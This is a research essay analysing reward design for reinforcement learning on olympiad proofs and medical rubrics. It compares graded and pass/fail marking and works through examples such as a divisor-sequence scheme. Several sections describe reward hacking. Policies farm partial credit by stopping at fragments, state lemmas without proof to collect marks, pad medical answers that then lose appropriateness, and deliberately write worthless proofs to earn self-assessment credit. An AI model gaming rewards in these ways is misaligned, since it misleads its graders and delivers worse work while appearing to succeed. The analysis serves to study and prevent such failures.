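Part of the gain may have come from the policy learning to fit the format of the marking schemes. The policy improved a lot on ProofBench, where the marking resembled its training reward. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the training schemes by ProofBench's method and marked the ProofBench proofs with ProofBench's own prompt. IMO-ProofBench has a different grading prompt, and the policy hardly improved on it.

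The gain on IMO-AnswerBench counts against that explanation, because a final answer is right or wrong whatever the marking scheme rewards. An earlier run also counts against it. Qu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the starting model, without fine-tuning, and saw noticeable improvement on both proof benchmarks. Fine-tuning may have captured most of the available gain on IMO-ProofBench before reinforcement learning began. The true change on that benchmark could also be several points in either direction, because Qu and colleagues report a spread of 2.9 points with the fine-tuned model's score of 39.5%.

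The gain on final answers doesn't show that the model found better ideas. Reinforcement learning also shortened the responses, and a model that stops rambling and finishes will give more correct answers and more complete proofs even without better ideas. We can't tell these effects apart using the scores alone. Format-fitting can't explain all the gains, but it could explain part of the gain on ProofBench.

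This is harder to check because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the schemes, provided the trusted marks for comparing the grader models, and marked the final proofs. Any bias of Gemini's that human examiners don't share could have affected all three stages. A member of the team who read a sample of the proofs found no clear evidence of reward hacking. Qu and colleagues didn't report a matching run with a pass/fail reward, so their results show that training on graded marks can work, but not that it works better than pass/fail.

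### What the grader needs to see

The evidence for marking schemes comes more from tests of graders than from training runs. In the static test by Ma and colleagues, giving graders the marking scheme reduced their average error more than giving them the reference solution. The gap was widest for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, whose average error was 2.84 marks with neither, 2.74 with the reference solution and 1.30 with the marking scheme.

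The scheme also helped the graders rank each problem's proofs, which matters more in training. The table gives the graders' rank correlation with the experts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Grader | Nothing | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.435 | 0.481 | 0.477 | 0.502 |
| o4-mini | 0.430 | 0.465 | 0.505 | 0.476 |
| GPT-5 | 0.404 | 0.501 | 0.536 | 0.532 |
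| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.319 | 0.410 | 0.488 | 0.529 |
| GPT-4o | 0.208 | 0.343 | 0.377 | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.102 | 0.289 | 0.450 | 0.429 |

Every grader ranked proofs worst without guidance, and the worse it did without guidance, the more the marking scheme helped. The scheme raised the correlation by only 0.042 for o3, but by 0.348 for DeepSeek-R1. This matters for training, where the grader has to be cheap. Even so, the best correlations are only a little above 0.5.

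The grading instructions also affected the models' marks. When Ma and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to follow the scheme literally, its average error fell from 1.342 to 1.231, but so did its rank correlation with the experts, from 0.529 to 0.475. The same happened with o4-mini. A developer who looked only at average error would have picked the instructions that ranked the proofs less well.

Gunjal and colleagues found a similar ordering when they trained models on medical questions. Their evidence is more direct, although it comes from a different task. They tested the models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A model scored 23.9% when the grader used in training saw neither a rubric nor a reference answer, and 31.7% when the grader saw a reference answer. With rubrics, the score was 32.0% when a model wrote them without a reference answer,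 34.8% when physicians wrote them, and 35.9% when a model wrote them from the reference answer.

Their test has the same weakness as QED-Nano's ProofBench score, since training with rubrics should help on a benchmark that scores with rubrics. They also tested models trained on science questions on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice benchmark that doesn't use rubrics. The best rubric method scored 7% higher there, in relative terms, than training with a grader that gave an overall score without a rubric. On HealthBench, which does use rubrics, the advantage was up to 31%.

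### Picking the best of sixteen proofs

Ma and colleagues also tested whether graded marks help find good proofs. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025 competitions, and experts marked all 464. For each problem, a grader then chose the proof it had marked highest, and the result was the experts' mark for that proof.

Proofs chosen using graded marks averaged 4.14 out of 7, compared with 2.48 for those chosen using a pass/fail grader. Choosing by the experts' own marks gave an average of 4.62, the highest possible with these proofs. The graded marks therefore closed 78% of the gap between the pass/fail grader and the ideal choice.

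A pass/fail grader gives every accepted proof the same score and every rejected proof the same lower score. Its scores therefore can't separate a 5-mark proof from a 7-mark proof if both pass, or identify the closest attempt if all 16 fail. The second problem must have been common here, since even the best of the 16 proofs averaged only 4.62 marks.

The gap between 4.14 and 2.48 doesn't come only from the finer scale. The higher figure comes from a grader that took the median of five o3 runs, each given both the reference solution and the marking scheme, whereas Ma and colleagues describe the pass/fail grader as naive. Graded marks without a scheme or a reference solution also did much worse than graded marks with a scheme. A fair test of the scale alone would give both graders the same information and the same number of runs.

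Even a fair selection test wouldn't answer most questions about training. Like the other static tests, it uses proofs by a model that hasn't trained against the grader. It also uses only the top mark in each group, while a training update uses all 16 marks, including the partial marks, on which graders are least reliable.

Selection may also make a pass/fail reward look worse than it would be in training. If three of 16 proofs are complete, a pass/fail reward reinforces those three and discourages the rest, so its inability to rank the failures hardly matters. It is weak mainly on problems where no proof in the group is complete. Picking a 4-mark proof from such a group is clearly better than picking a worthless one, but training a policy to write more 4-mark proofs may not eventually lead it to write 7-mark ones, which is what partial credit has to achieve.

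### Other proof-training systems

Three other reports describe reinforcement learning on proofs, two of them from after April 2026. None of them uses problem-specific marking schemes.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader on proofs that mathematicians had scored. It applies the same rubric to every problem, without a reference solution, and gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap. This reward is graded, but it gives no credit for partial progress. A score of 0.5 corresponds roughly to a 5 or a 6 on a seven-point scale, so a 3-mark proof would get 0.

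The policy has to assess its own proof as well. The full reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = (1-|s'-s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

where R_Y is the grader's score s for the proof, s′ is the score the policy predicted for itself, and R_meta is a rating of the policy's written self-assessment. R_format is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. If the layout is right and an accurate self-assessment gets the top rating, the rewards are:

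| Proof's score | Policy's own prediction | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 at most |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A worthless proof that the policy correctly rates as worthless therefore earns 0.24, equivalent to between 1 and 2 marks out of 7. Shao and colleagues intend this, because they want the policy to report its errors and fix them before it finishes. But the policy can collect this partial credit without making any mathematical progress.

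Rating the written assessment closes a loophole that Shao and colleagues found in the grader's training. A grader rewarded only for predicting the right score could invent errors that weren't in the proof and still get full reward. They therefore trained another model to check whether the errors were real, and the average quality of the grader's reports, as that model rated them, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

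*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeekMath-V2 as the grader but reduced its output to pass or fail. The update subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The runs used eight proofs per problem, so if only one passes, it gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125.

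Since only a valid proof earns reward, they needed other ways for the policy to learn from hard problems. If exactly one proof in a group succeeds, they store it and mix it into later batches until the policy solves the problem more regularly. When a group's average reward is below 0.5, they turn its failed proofs into new tasks in which the policy has to find and repair the errors. Before grading, they replace garbled or severely repetitive responses with a fallback answer so the policy can't earn reward by confusing the grader.

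This stage raised the score on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench from 25.2% to 38.1%, while the score on the easier half barely changed, from 76.7% to 77.1%. A pass/fail reward can produce gains on hard proofs, at least when combined with replay and repair tasks. QED-Nano gained only 0.5 points on the whole benchmark, but the two results aren't comparable because Li and colleagues trained a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, that had already been through a round of reinforcement learning on final answers.

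In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra with a reward largely taken from DeepSeekMath-V2, but without the self-assessment term, so only the score for the proof counts. They left out hard problems, keeping 9,597 that the starting model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts, and sampled 16 proofs for each. On a test set of 30 problems, using a pipeline that writes, checks and revises proofs, the starting model earned 162 of 210 marks and the version after reinforcement learning earned 180. A jury of three language models gave the marks.

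| System | Reward for a proof | Marking scheme | Credit for incomplete progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| QED-Nano | 0 to 7 | One per problem | Yes |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 0, 0.5 or 1 | General rubric | No, apart from credit for self-assessment |
| Li and colleagues | 0 or 1 | None | No |
| Moshkov and colleagues | 0, 0.5 or 1 | General rubric | No |

Moshkov and colleagues also entered a system that combined three versions of their model in the 2026 IMO, where official graders gave it 30 marks out of 42. It got full marks on four problems and 1 mark each on Problems 3 and 6. Their own model graders had given it about 32, with the whole difference coming from those two problems. The graders that steered the search and the separate jury made the same mistake, so more model graders of this kind would not necessarily have caught it.

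## When partial marks pay better than a full attempt

Suppose the policy can solve a problem only some of the time. It can write a full attempt, which may fail, or write up the part it reliably gets right and stop. With partial credit, stopping can earn more marks on average, although it never produces a complete proof.

Let p be the probability that a full attempt succeeds and earns 7 marks. A failed attempt earns b marks, and a safe fragment always earns f marks. The full attempt earns 7p + b(1 − p) on average, so the fragment earns more when

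$$p < \frac{f-b}{7-b}$$

If a fragment earns f = 3 marks and a failed attempt earns b = 1, the threshold is 2/6, or one third. A policy that solves the problem in one attempt out of four averages 2.5 marks by attempting a full proof and 3 by stopping at the fragment. With a pass/fail reward, fragments and failed attempts both earn 0, so the threshold is 0 and the fragment never earns more than a full attempt.

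| Marks for the fragment | Marks for a failed full attempt | The fragment pays better if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 14% |
| 2 | 1 | 17% |
| 3 | 0 | 43% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | Never |

The last row covers a failed attempt that contains the fragment and still gets credit for it. On the USAMO polynomial problem, an attempt that proves the reduction and the pigeonhole step and then goes wrong can still earn 3 marks, so the policy loses nothing by continuing. Stopping early earns a higher reward only when a failed attempt gets fewer marks than the fragment would get on its own.

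A full attempt can score lower than a partial one if a false claim later in the proof triggers a deduction. A long attempt can also run out of room. Qu and colleagues limited responses to 50,000 tokens, a limit their fine-tuned model often exceeded. If a response is cut off while the model is still reasoning, the grader has no proof to mark, and b is 0.

A generous grader also raises the threshold. If it gives every incomplete proof 1 extra mark, the fragment gets 4 and the failed attempt 2, but the complete proof stays at 7, so the threshold rises from 33% to 40%.

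Hugging Face's *QED Math Environment*, a software package that adapts QED-Nano's grading for other training runs, can penalise length by multiplying the reward by a discount for every token, though it doesn't by default. With a discount of 0.99999, a 50,000-token attempt keeps about 61% of its reward and a 10,000-token fragment about 90%. This raises the threshold from 33% to about 58% when f = 3 and b = 1.

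The inequality uses p, the policy's current chance of success. If practice on full attempts would eventually raise p from 20% to 50%, attempting full proofs would be better in the long run. But each update compares only the marks of the proofs in the current group, and a policy that shifts towards fragments gets less practice at full attempts.

### One group of sixteen

The same effect appears in the advantages, which are the marks minus the group's mean. Take a group of 16 with one complete proof at 7 marks, five fragments at 3 and ten failures at 0. The mean is 22/16 = 1.375. The complete proof has an advantage of 5.625 and each fragment has 1.625, so the five fragments have 8.125 in total.

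| Marks per fragment | Group mean | Complete proof | Each fragment | Five fragments together | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.375 | +5.625 | +1.625 | +8.125 | −1.375 |
| 1 | 0.75 | +6.25 | +0.25 | +1.25 | −0.75 |
| 0, as with pass/fail | 0.4375 | +6.5625 | −0.4375 | −2.1875 | −0.4375 |

The complete proof still gets the strongest push of any single text. But the fragments may follow the same pattern, such as proving one lemma and stopping, and their pushes toward that pattern add up. With these numbers, their combined push is larger than the proof's whenever each fragment earns more than about 2.3 marks.

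The complete proof may share habits with the failures. Suppose all ten failures were full attempts, so that 11 responses tried to prove the whole statement and one succeeded. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so an opening shared by all 11 gets the sum of their advantages, 5.625 − 13.75 = −8.125. On balance, the update discourages full attempts, unless the policy can distinguish the successful attempt from the rest. The inequality gives the same result, since the 11 attempts average only 0.64 marks and each fragment earns 3.

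Cutting the fragments to 1 mark makes the complete proof's push five times as large as the fragments' combined push. A full attempt is still not quite worthwhile, because full attempts average 0.64 marks and a fragment earns 1. A second success among the 11 attempts would raise their average to 1.27 and make trying worthwhile.

If another failure takes the place of the complete proof, the policy learns nothing from this group under a pass/fail reward. If fragments earn 3 marks instead, the mean is 0.9375 and each fragment has an advantage of 2.0625, so the policy learns only to write more fragments.

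If the training method divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, as standard GRPO does, cutting the mark for fragments to 1 favours complete proofs only in groups that contain one. In other groups, the division cancels the size of the partial mark.

### When a fragment is progress

The case for partial credit depends on these same hopeless groups. Qu and colleagues argue that their marking schemes encourage gradual improvement by giving the policy dense, informative feedback instead of rare signals of success.

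Suppose a proof needs two steps, and the policy gets each right 20% of the time, independently. Then 4% of its attempts are complete proofs, and a group of 16 attempts has about a 52% chance of containing none. If partial marks for the first step raise its success rate to 80%, 16% of attempts are complete proofs, and the chance of a group without one falls to about 6%. Even a pass/fail reward would then usually have a complete proof to reinforce.

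This works only if the fragment is a step that the policy can build on. In the USAMO scheme, the pigeonhole step leads to the next step of the proof. The special case k = 1 gives little information about larger k. Proving the lemma about neighbouring zero coefficients more frequently helps only if the policy also finds the steps that connect the lemma to the polynomial.

Farming partial credit stops being reinforced once all 16 proofs earn the same 3 marks, because each score then equals the mean. If one proof then earns 7, the mean rises to 3.25, so the complete proof has an advantage of 3.75 and the others have −0.25 each. The policy can still learn to write complete proofs, as long as it sometimes tries the whole problem.

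QED-Nano is the closest thing to a test of this in proof training, but it probably had few groups of attempts without a complete proof. Hugging Face's package counts only a mark of 7 as correct and describes this as QED-Nano's own definition. If Qu and colleagues used that definition to choose their problems, their run shows that partial credit can work alongside complete proofs, but it provides little evidence about whether partial credit helps when there are none.

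The trained policy doesn't seem to have stopped writing full proofs. The person who read a sample of its proofs described them as well structured, explicit and easy to follow, with a strong preference for heavy computation in geometry. But the model had learned to write full proofs by imitation before reinforcement learning began, so it started with little tendency to write fragments.

Outside proofs, *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on partial credit from weighted criteria based on source passages that the model didn't see. It reports gains on rubric tasks held out from training and on other reasoning benchmarks. On the other benchmarks, it compares the trained model with the original, so some of the gain there may come from the supervised training that preceded reinforcement learning.

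### Compensation

Simply adding up the marks also lets easy items make up for a missing essential one, which is known as compensation. ProofBench's instructions allow up to 3 marks for routine work on a problem, so an attempt without the central idea can score the same as one that has it and little else.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured compensation during training on medicine, science, dialogue and writing, but did not test proofs. The main experiments used medical questions, such as one from a parent whose baby has a fever. The researchers trained the open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B using GRPO, with eight responses per question, 300 training steps and three runs with different random seeds. A judge model checked each response against a list of criteria, often 20 to 30, and the reward was the weighted sum.

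A language model scored the trained models in two ways. Coverage measures how well a response meets criteria written for the specific question, much like those used in training. Appropriateness uses criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were never used in training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

After training, Qwen3-4B's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the drop came early. In a repeat of the training run, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. Two judges that compared pairs of answers without seeing any criteria also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of the pairs with a clear winner and the other in 94%.

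The trained model wrote answers four times as long. Its answer about the baby's fever ran to almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another case, it wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising a call to emergency services.

The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, whereas a harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1 point. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points. A model could therefore omit that recommendation, name a relevant item and still earn a higher reward.

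Experiments gave little support to several other explanations. Training with a shorter length limit shortened answers by 42%, but appropriateness was still only 27.1. Tripling the weight of critical criteria left it at 25.3. A penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning.

### Criteria that must hold together

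The remedy keeps the criteria but awards marks for groups of them. Before training, a model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns its marks only if the response meets every criterion in it. The full version, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's marks whatever else the response contains.

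| Reward used to train Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same criteria, word for word, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| The same rewritten groups, with graded credit for each | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One rewritten group for the whole list | 36.9 | 33.5 |
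| The original list, with one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovers almost a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that adding their scores separately caused part of the damage. But every trained version still scores well below the untrained model. The group scores are still added together, so a response can gain by covering more groups, and ProRubric's answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's.

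Graded credit within each group did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on a strict pass or fail. None of the versions that worked rewarded each small item separately.

With a single all-or-nothing group, all eight responses got the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of eight sampled during training, so the policy had nothing to learn from those sets. This slightly lowered coverage, but appropriateness was as good.

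The effect of grouping is easy to calculate if the criteria hold independently of each other. For a group with total weight w, raising the probability of criterion i by a small amount raises the expected reward by that amount times

$$w\prod_{j\neq i}p_j$$

where the product runs over the probabilities of the other criteria in the group. Suppose a group has three criteria. If the other two each hold 20% of the time, improving the third is worth only 0.04w per unit of probability. If they each hold 90% of the time, it is worth 0.81w. In a plain sum, a criterion is worth the same whether the rest of the answer is good or bad.

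These numbers from medical checklists don't apply directly to proofs, because many medical criteria only require a mention, while a marking scheme for proofs has a few checkpoints that require mathematical arguments. The study's science questions are a closer match, because their criteria can require a specific derivation, and 195 of 300 edits that only named an item left the reward unchanged. Appropriateness still fell by 11.2 points in science, where the reward gave credit for correct material that no one had asked for and answers became bloated. In writing, appropriateness rose by 16.0 points, so a weighted sum isn't always harmful.

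The science result is also less certain. One of the two judges that saw no criteria chose the trained model in almost every decided pair, and the other chose the untrained model in 90% of them. Grouping the criteria word for word helped much less in science than in medicine.

A similar grouping is possible for proofs. In the USAMO scheme, the pigeonhole step, the consecutive zeros and the lemma could form one 6-mark group, leaving the reduction as a separate 1-mark item:

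| Attempt | Plain sum | With the 6-mark group |
|---|---|---|
| Complete proof | 7 | 7 |
| Everything except the reduction | 6 | 6 |
| Everything except the lemma | 5 | 1 |
| Reduction and pigeonhole | 3 | 1 |
| Reduction and lemma | 3 | 1 |
| Lemma only | 2 | 0 |

This removes the reward for collecting unconnected pieces, but it also gives the same mark to an attempt that lacks only the lemma and one that stops at the reduction. The only possible marks are 0, 1, 6 and 7.

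### Scales without the middle marks

Hugging Face's package has a grading prompt that allows only the marks 0, 1, 6 and 7. A separate option lets the grader use the full scale, then changes every mark from 1 to 5 into a 1. The default follows QED-Nano and keeps all eight marks.

IMO-ProofBench, the Google DeepMind benchmark on which QED-Nano hardly improved during reinforcement learning, uses the same four marks for automatic grading. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) defines them as correct (7), almost correct (6), partial progress (1) and incorrect (0). A proof with a major unproved component can't get 6. To get 1, it needs substantial progress listed in the problem's grading guidelines, so a first observation or a reformulation usually gets 0. The paper uses this scale to test models, not as a training reward. Its human experts can give any whole mark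 from 0 to 7.

Luong and colleagues chose the four ratings for simplicity and to reduce the noise of fine-grained marking. They also observe that human examiners give most olympiad solutions either 5 to 7 marks or 0 to 2. Using 1,000 proofs marked by experts, they calculated that even a perfect grader limited to the four ratings would be off by an average of 3.9% of the scale, or about a quarter of a mark. The best model they tested was off by 18.4%, or about 1.3 marks, when it saw only the problem and the proof. Rounding is therefore a small part of the error, although the differences between marks that it removes may matter more in a training reward than in a test.

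The table shows the reward a correct grader would give on each scale. For the four-mark scale, it follows Luong and colleagues' grouping, which counts expert marks of 4 to 6 as almost correct and 1 to 3 as partial progress. The DeepSeekMath-V2 column is approximate because that scheme defines its three levels by descriptions of proofs instead of marks. The column also leaves out the credit for self-assessment.

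| Expert mark | Full scale | Only 0, 1, 6, 7 | Marks 1–5 become 1 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | Pass from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting marks of 1 to 5 as 1 lowers the threshold in the inequality to at most one seventh, because no fragment can then earn more than 1 mark. But a policy gets no extra reward for improving its attempts from 1 mark to 5. Chen reads an olympiad mark of 5 as an essentially solved problem with a small gap, and such a proof would get the same reward as a modest start.

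Collapsing the middle marks also changes which grading errors matter. If the grader gives one fragment 2 marks and an equally good one 4, both become 1 and the error disappears. If it gives a nearly complete proof 5 marks on one grading and 6 on another, the difference grows from 1 mark to 5.

Grading errors remain at the bottom of the scale. When Luong and colleagues compared their grader with human experts on 840 proofs by 14 models, the grader most often confused the "incorrect" and "partial progress" categories. If no proof in a training group is nearly complete, a four-mark scale can only give each one 0 or 1, so mistaking a worthless text for partial progress can determine which response the update reinforces.

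This scale may also help explain why QED-Nano gained so much more on ProofBench than on IMO-ProofBench. If a policy's incomplete proofs improve from 2 marks to 4 on ProofBench's full scale, they would probably still get 1 mark under the IMO-ProofBench prompt. Some of the ProofBench gain could therefore come from better incomplete proofs rather than a larger number of complete ones. The two benchmarks also contain different problems, which could explain the difference instead. Counting the proofs that earned 7 marks before and after reinforcement learning would show whether the number of complete proofs increased.

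Pass/fail marking discards even more detail. The grader prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes the levels of the 0–7 scale, but has the grader decide only whether the proof is correct (6 or 7) or incorrect (0 to 5). If this verdict is the reward, a fragment can't earn as much as a complete proof, but the policy also has no reason to turn a 6 into a 7.

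DeepSeekMath-V2's three levels keep the incentive to fix minor errors, since a proof with such errors gets 0.5 and a rigorous one gets 1. Anything short of an essentially correct proof gets 0. In the group of 16, the fragments would earn nothing for their mathematics, and a group without a nearly complete proof would provide no signal about the mathematics.

However, the system's credit for self-assessment brings back a safe option, because the policy can write a worthless proof and collect 0.24 for rating it correctly. A policy that makes a serious attempt and always claims success earns 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, so its average reward is p, its chance of success. When p is below 0.24, deliberately writing a worthless proof earns more on average. This advantage disappears if the policy can recognise its failed attempts, because honestly reporting a serious failure earns the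 same 0.24.

Shao and colleagues found that, without this training, the policy tended to label its proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws in them. When they later let the trained model revise its proofs many times, it typically identified the real errors in the proofs it couldn't complete.

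## Marks for stating a lemma without proving it

The easiest way to earn a checkpoint's marks is to state its conclusion without proving it. This works when the scheme gives marks for stating a result that the proof was supposed to establish, or when the grader accepts the statement in place of an argument.

### Assertion, citation and partial proof

In the USAMO polynomial problem, a contestant can cite Rolle's theorem without proving it, because the result is well known and doesn't depend on the problem. The contestant only has to show that it applies. The lemma about neighbouring zero coefficients, however, is one of the things the solution has to establish. A contestant who proves it and then gets stuck has a partial result, but one who only states it has proved nothing. The ProofBench scheme gives 2 marks for proving the lemma and none for merely stating theorems.

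It can be hard to say which results are well known enough to cite. When Ma and colleagues asked models to write proofs, they allowed any result with a name and something like a Wikipedia page. They warned that citing a result from a research paper, beyond what schools and early university courses teach, would get a zero. They also asked the models to admit when they couldn't prove a step.

### What the experts found in generated schemes

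The experts' most serious complaint about Ma and colleagues' model-written schemes was that many gave marks for merely stating a lemma, definition or formula, without requiring a proof or any sign of why the statement mattered.

There is no count of how many schemes had the fault. The comments come from rounds when Ma and colleagues were still choosing a model and a prompt, and they later revised the prompt, so the comments don't show how common the fault is in the final dataset.

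Still, the published scheme-writing prompt doesn't require checkpoints to ask for a proof. It tells the model to list conjectures without proof among the zero-credit items and leaves the wording of the checkpoints to the model. The rejected longer prompt at least included an example of how a human examiner deals with the problem, taken from a USEMO question about whether infinitely many integers contain the digits 2, 0, 2, 3 in a row in every base from 4 to 10,000. The natural solution is an induction that adds the digits in a new base without disturbing them in the earlier ones. Chen's scheme gives 0 for just mentioning induction, and doesn't accept a mere claim that some congruence exists as a solution.

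### A sequence built from divisors

Qu and colleagues printed three of the schemes that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for QED-Nano's training problems. One is for a problem that asks for a proof that a sequence eventually repeats in a cycle. The sequence starts at a₁ = 1 and continues with aₙ₊₁ = d(aₙ) + c, where d(m) is the number of divisors of m and c is a fixed positive integer. For c = 2, it runs 1, 3, 4, 5, 4, 5, and so on.

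A complete proof is short. Every divisor of m except m itself is at most m/2, so d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1. So if aₙ ≤ 2c + 1, then aₙ has at most c + 1 divisors and aₙ₊₁ ≤ 2c + 1. Since the sequence starts at 1, it never exceeds 2c + 1. It has infinitely many terms and only finitely many possible values, so by the pigeonhole principle some value occurs twice. Each term determines the next, so the sequence repeats from there.

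The scheme divides the 7 marks like this:

| Checkpoint | Marks |
|---|---|
| State or prove that d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1, or a stronger bound | 1 |
| Combine the bound with the recurrence to get aₙ₊₁ ≤ aₙ/2 + C for some constant C | 2 |
| Conclude that the sequence is bounded, for example by induction | 2 |
| Apply the pigeonhole principle to show that a value repeats | 1 |
| Conclude that the sequence is periodic because each term determines the next | 1 |

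Now consider this three-sentence answer, written for illustration:

> For every positive integer m, d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1. Hence the sequence (aₙ) is bounded. By the pigeonhole principle some value occurs twice, and since each term determines the next, the sequence is periodic from that point on.

All three sentences are true, but they leave out the main step, which is the proof that the sequence is bounded. The first sentence earns 1 mark because a statement is enough for that checkpoint, and under the scheme, leaving the bound unproved loses no marks. "Hence the sequence is bounded" earns nothing because it gives neither the inequality nor the induction.

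The last sentence satisfies both remaining checkpoints, which are worth 2 marks in total. But the scheme also lists a zero-credit item for saying that the sequence is periodic because it is bounded, without proving that it is bounded. The answer gets 3 out of 7 if that item only means that the claim earns no extra marks, but 1 if it cancels the two checkpoints. The instructions for writing schemes define zero-credit items as arguments that earn 0, but don't cover the case where the same sentence also satisfies a checkpoint.

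There is some justification for 3 marks, because the last sentence correctly argues that a bounded sequence of this kind must become periodic. If the answer had included the condition "if the sequence is bounded", it would have been an honest partial result, although a routine one that would probably earn no marks on Chen's scale.

The higher mark matters more when other attempts at the same problem are in the group:

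| Attempt | Zero-credit item adds nothing | Zero-credit item cancels checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| States the divisor bound and stops | 1 | 1 |
| The three-sentence answer | 3 | 1 |
| Proves the divisor bound, derives aₙ₊₁ ≤ aₙ/2 + C and stops | 3 | 3 |
| Proves that the sequence is bounded and stops | 5 | 5 |
| Complete proof that states the divisor bound without proving it | 7 | 7 |

On the more generous reading, the three-sentence answer earns as many marks as an attempt that finds the key inequality. The two would have the same advantage in training, so the update would reinforce them equally.

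The mark for stating the bound has some justification, since a contestant with a complete proof shouldn't lose a mark for citing such an elementary fact. If the marks add up to 7 and the bound has its own checkpoint, a complete proof that cites the bound can reach 7 only if the citation earns that mark. But then any fragment that states the bound earns it too. Human markers often avoid this by starting a complete solution at 7 instead of adding up marks for each item.

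An additive scheme can avoid it as well. It could give 3 marks for deriving the inequality from a divisor bound, which the contestant may cite, and no separate mark for the bound. It could also give the last 2 marks only to attempts that prove the sequence bounded. The attempts in the table would then earn 0, 0, 3, 5 and 7. Someone who proves only the divisor bound would lose a mark, but that proof is one line long.

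### When naming a theorem solves the problem

Another of Qu and colleagues' schemes is harder to judge. The problem asks how many pairs of grid paths never share a point. Path A runs from (0,0) to (4,4), path B runs from (2,0) to (6,4), and both move in unit steps up or to the right.

Each path has 8 steps, 4 of them upward, so there are 70 choices for each and 4,900 pairs. To count the pairs that meet, we take the first point the two paths share and swap the parts of the paths after it. This turns the pair into a path from (0,0) to (6,4) and a path from (2,0) to (4,4). There are 210 paths of the first kind and 15 of the second, so 3,150 pairs meet and 1,750 don't.

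The Lindström–Gessel–Viennot lemma, a well-known result in combinatorics, packages this argument as a determinant. A solution that relies on it can be one line long:

> By the Lindström–Gessel–Viennot lemma, the number of pairs is C(8,4)² − C(10,4)·C(6,2) = 4900 − 3150 = 1750.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The scheme gives 1 mark for the total number of pairs, 2 for setting up the swap or the determinant, 1 for the correct swapped endpoints, 1 for justifying the subtraction, 1 for the value 3,150 and 1 for the answer. Citing the lemma counts as the justification, so the line earns all 7 marks. Without the lemma's name, the same line would lose the justification mark and get 6, or 5 if the grader also applied the scheme's separate 1-mark deduction for giving the formula with no reason.

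The line leaves out a condition that the proof depends on. For two paths, the lemma gives the number of non-meeting pairs with the intended endpoints minus the number with the endpoints swapped, so the answer is right only because the second number is 0. The solution would be complete with one more sentence explaining that a path from (0,0) to (6,4) starts to the left of a path from (2,0) to (4,4) and finishes to its right, so the two have to meet.

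The formula can give a wrong answer when the condition fails. If the problem had asked for non-meeting pairs with the swapped endpoints, the same formula would give 3,150 − 4,900 = −1,750, but the correct answer is 0. The scheme gives the justification mark either for noting that all swapped pairs meet or for citing the lemma, on the grounds that the lemma accounts for this. Strictly, anyone who uses the lemma has to check the condition themselves.

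Accepting the lemma without proof is a much smaller fault than accepting an unproved claim about the sequence. The lemma is a general theorem, the formula uses the right numbers, and choosing the lemma is most of the work. A program could also check the answer. The rule that Ma and colleagues gave their models doesn't settle this case, because the lemma has a name and a Wikipedia page but most early university courses don't teach it.

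### What the written safeguards leave to the grader

In training, Qu and colleagues also gave the grader a prompt, adapted from ProofBench, that allows credit for intermediate claims "only if adequately justified". For the three-sentence answer, this rule conflicts with the scheme, which accepts a bare statement of the divisor bound. Because the prompt requires the grader to follow the scheme too, a grader could give the opening sentence 0 marks or 1. Together with the two readings of the zero-credit item, this makes a total of 0, 1, 2 or 3 defensible.

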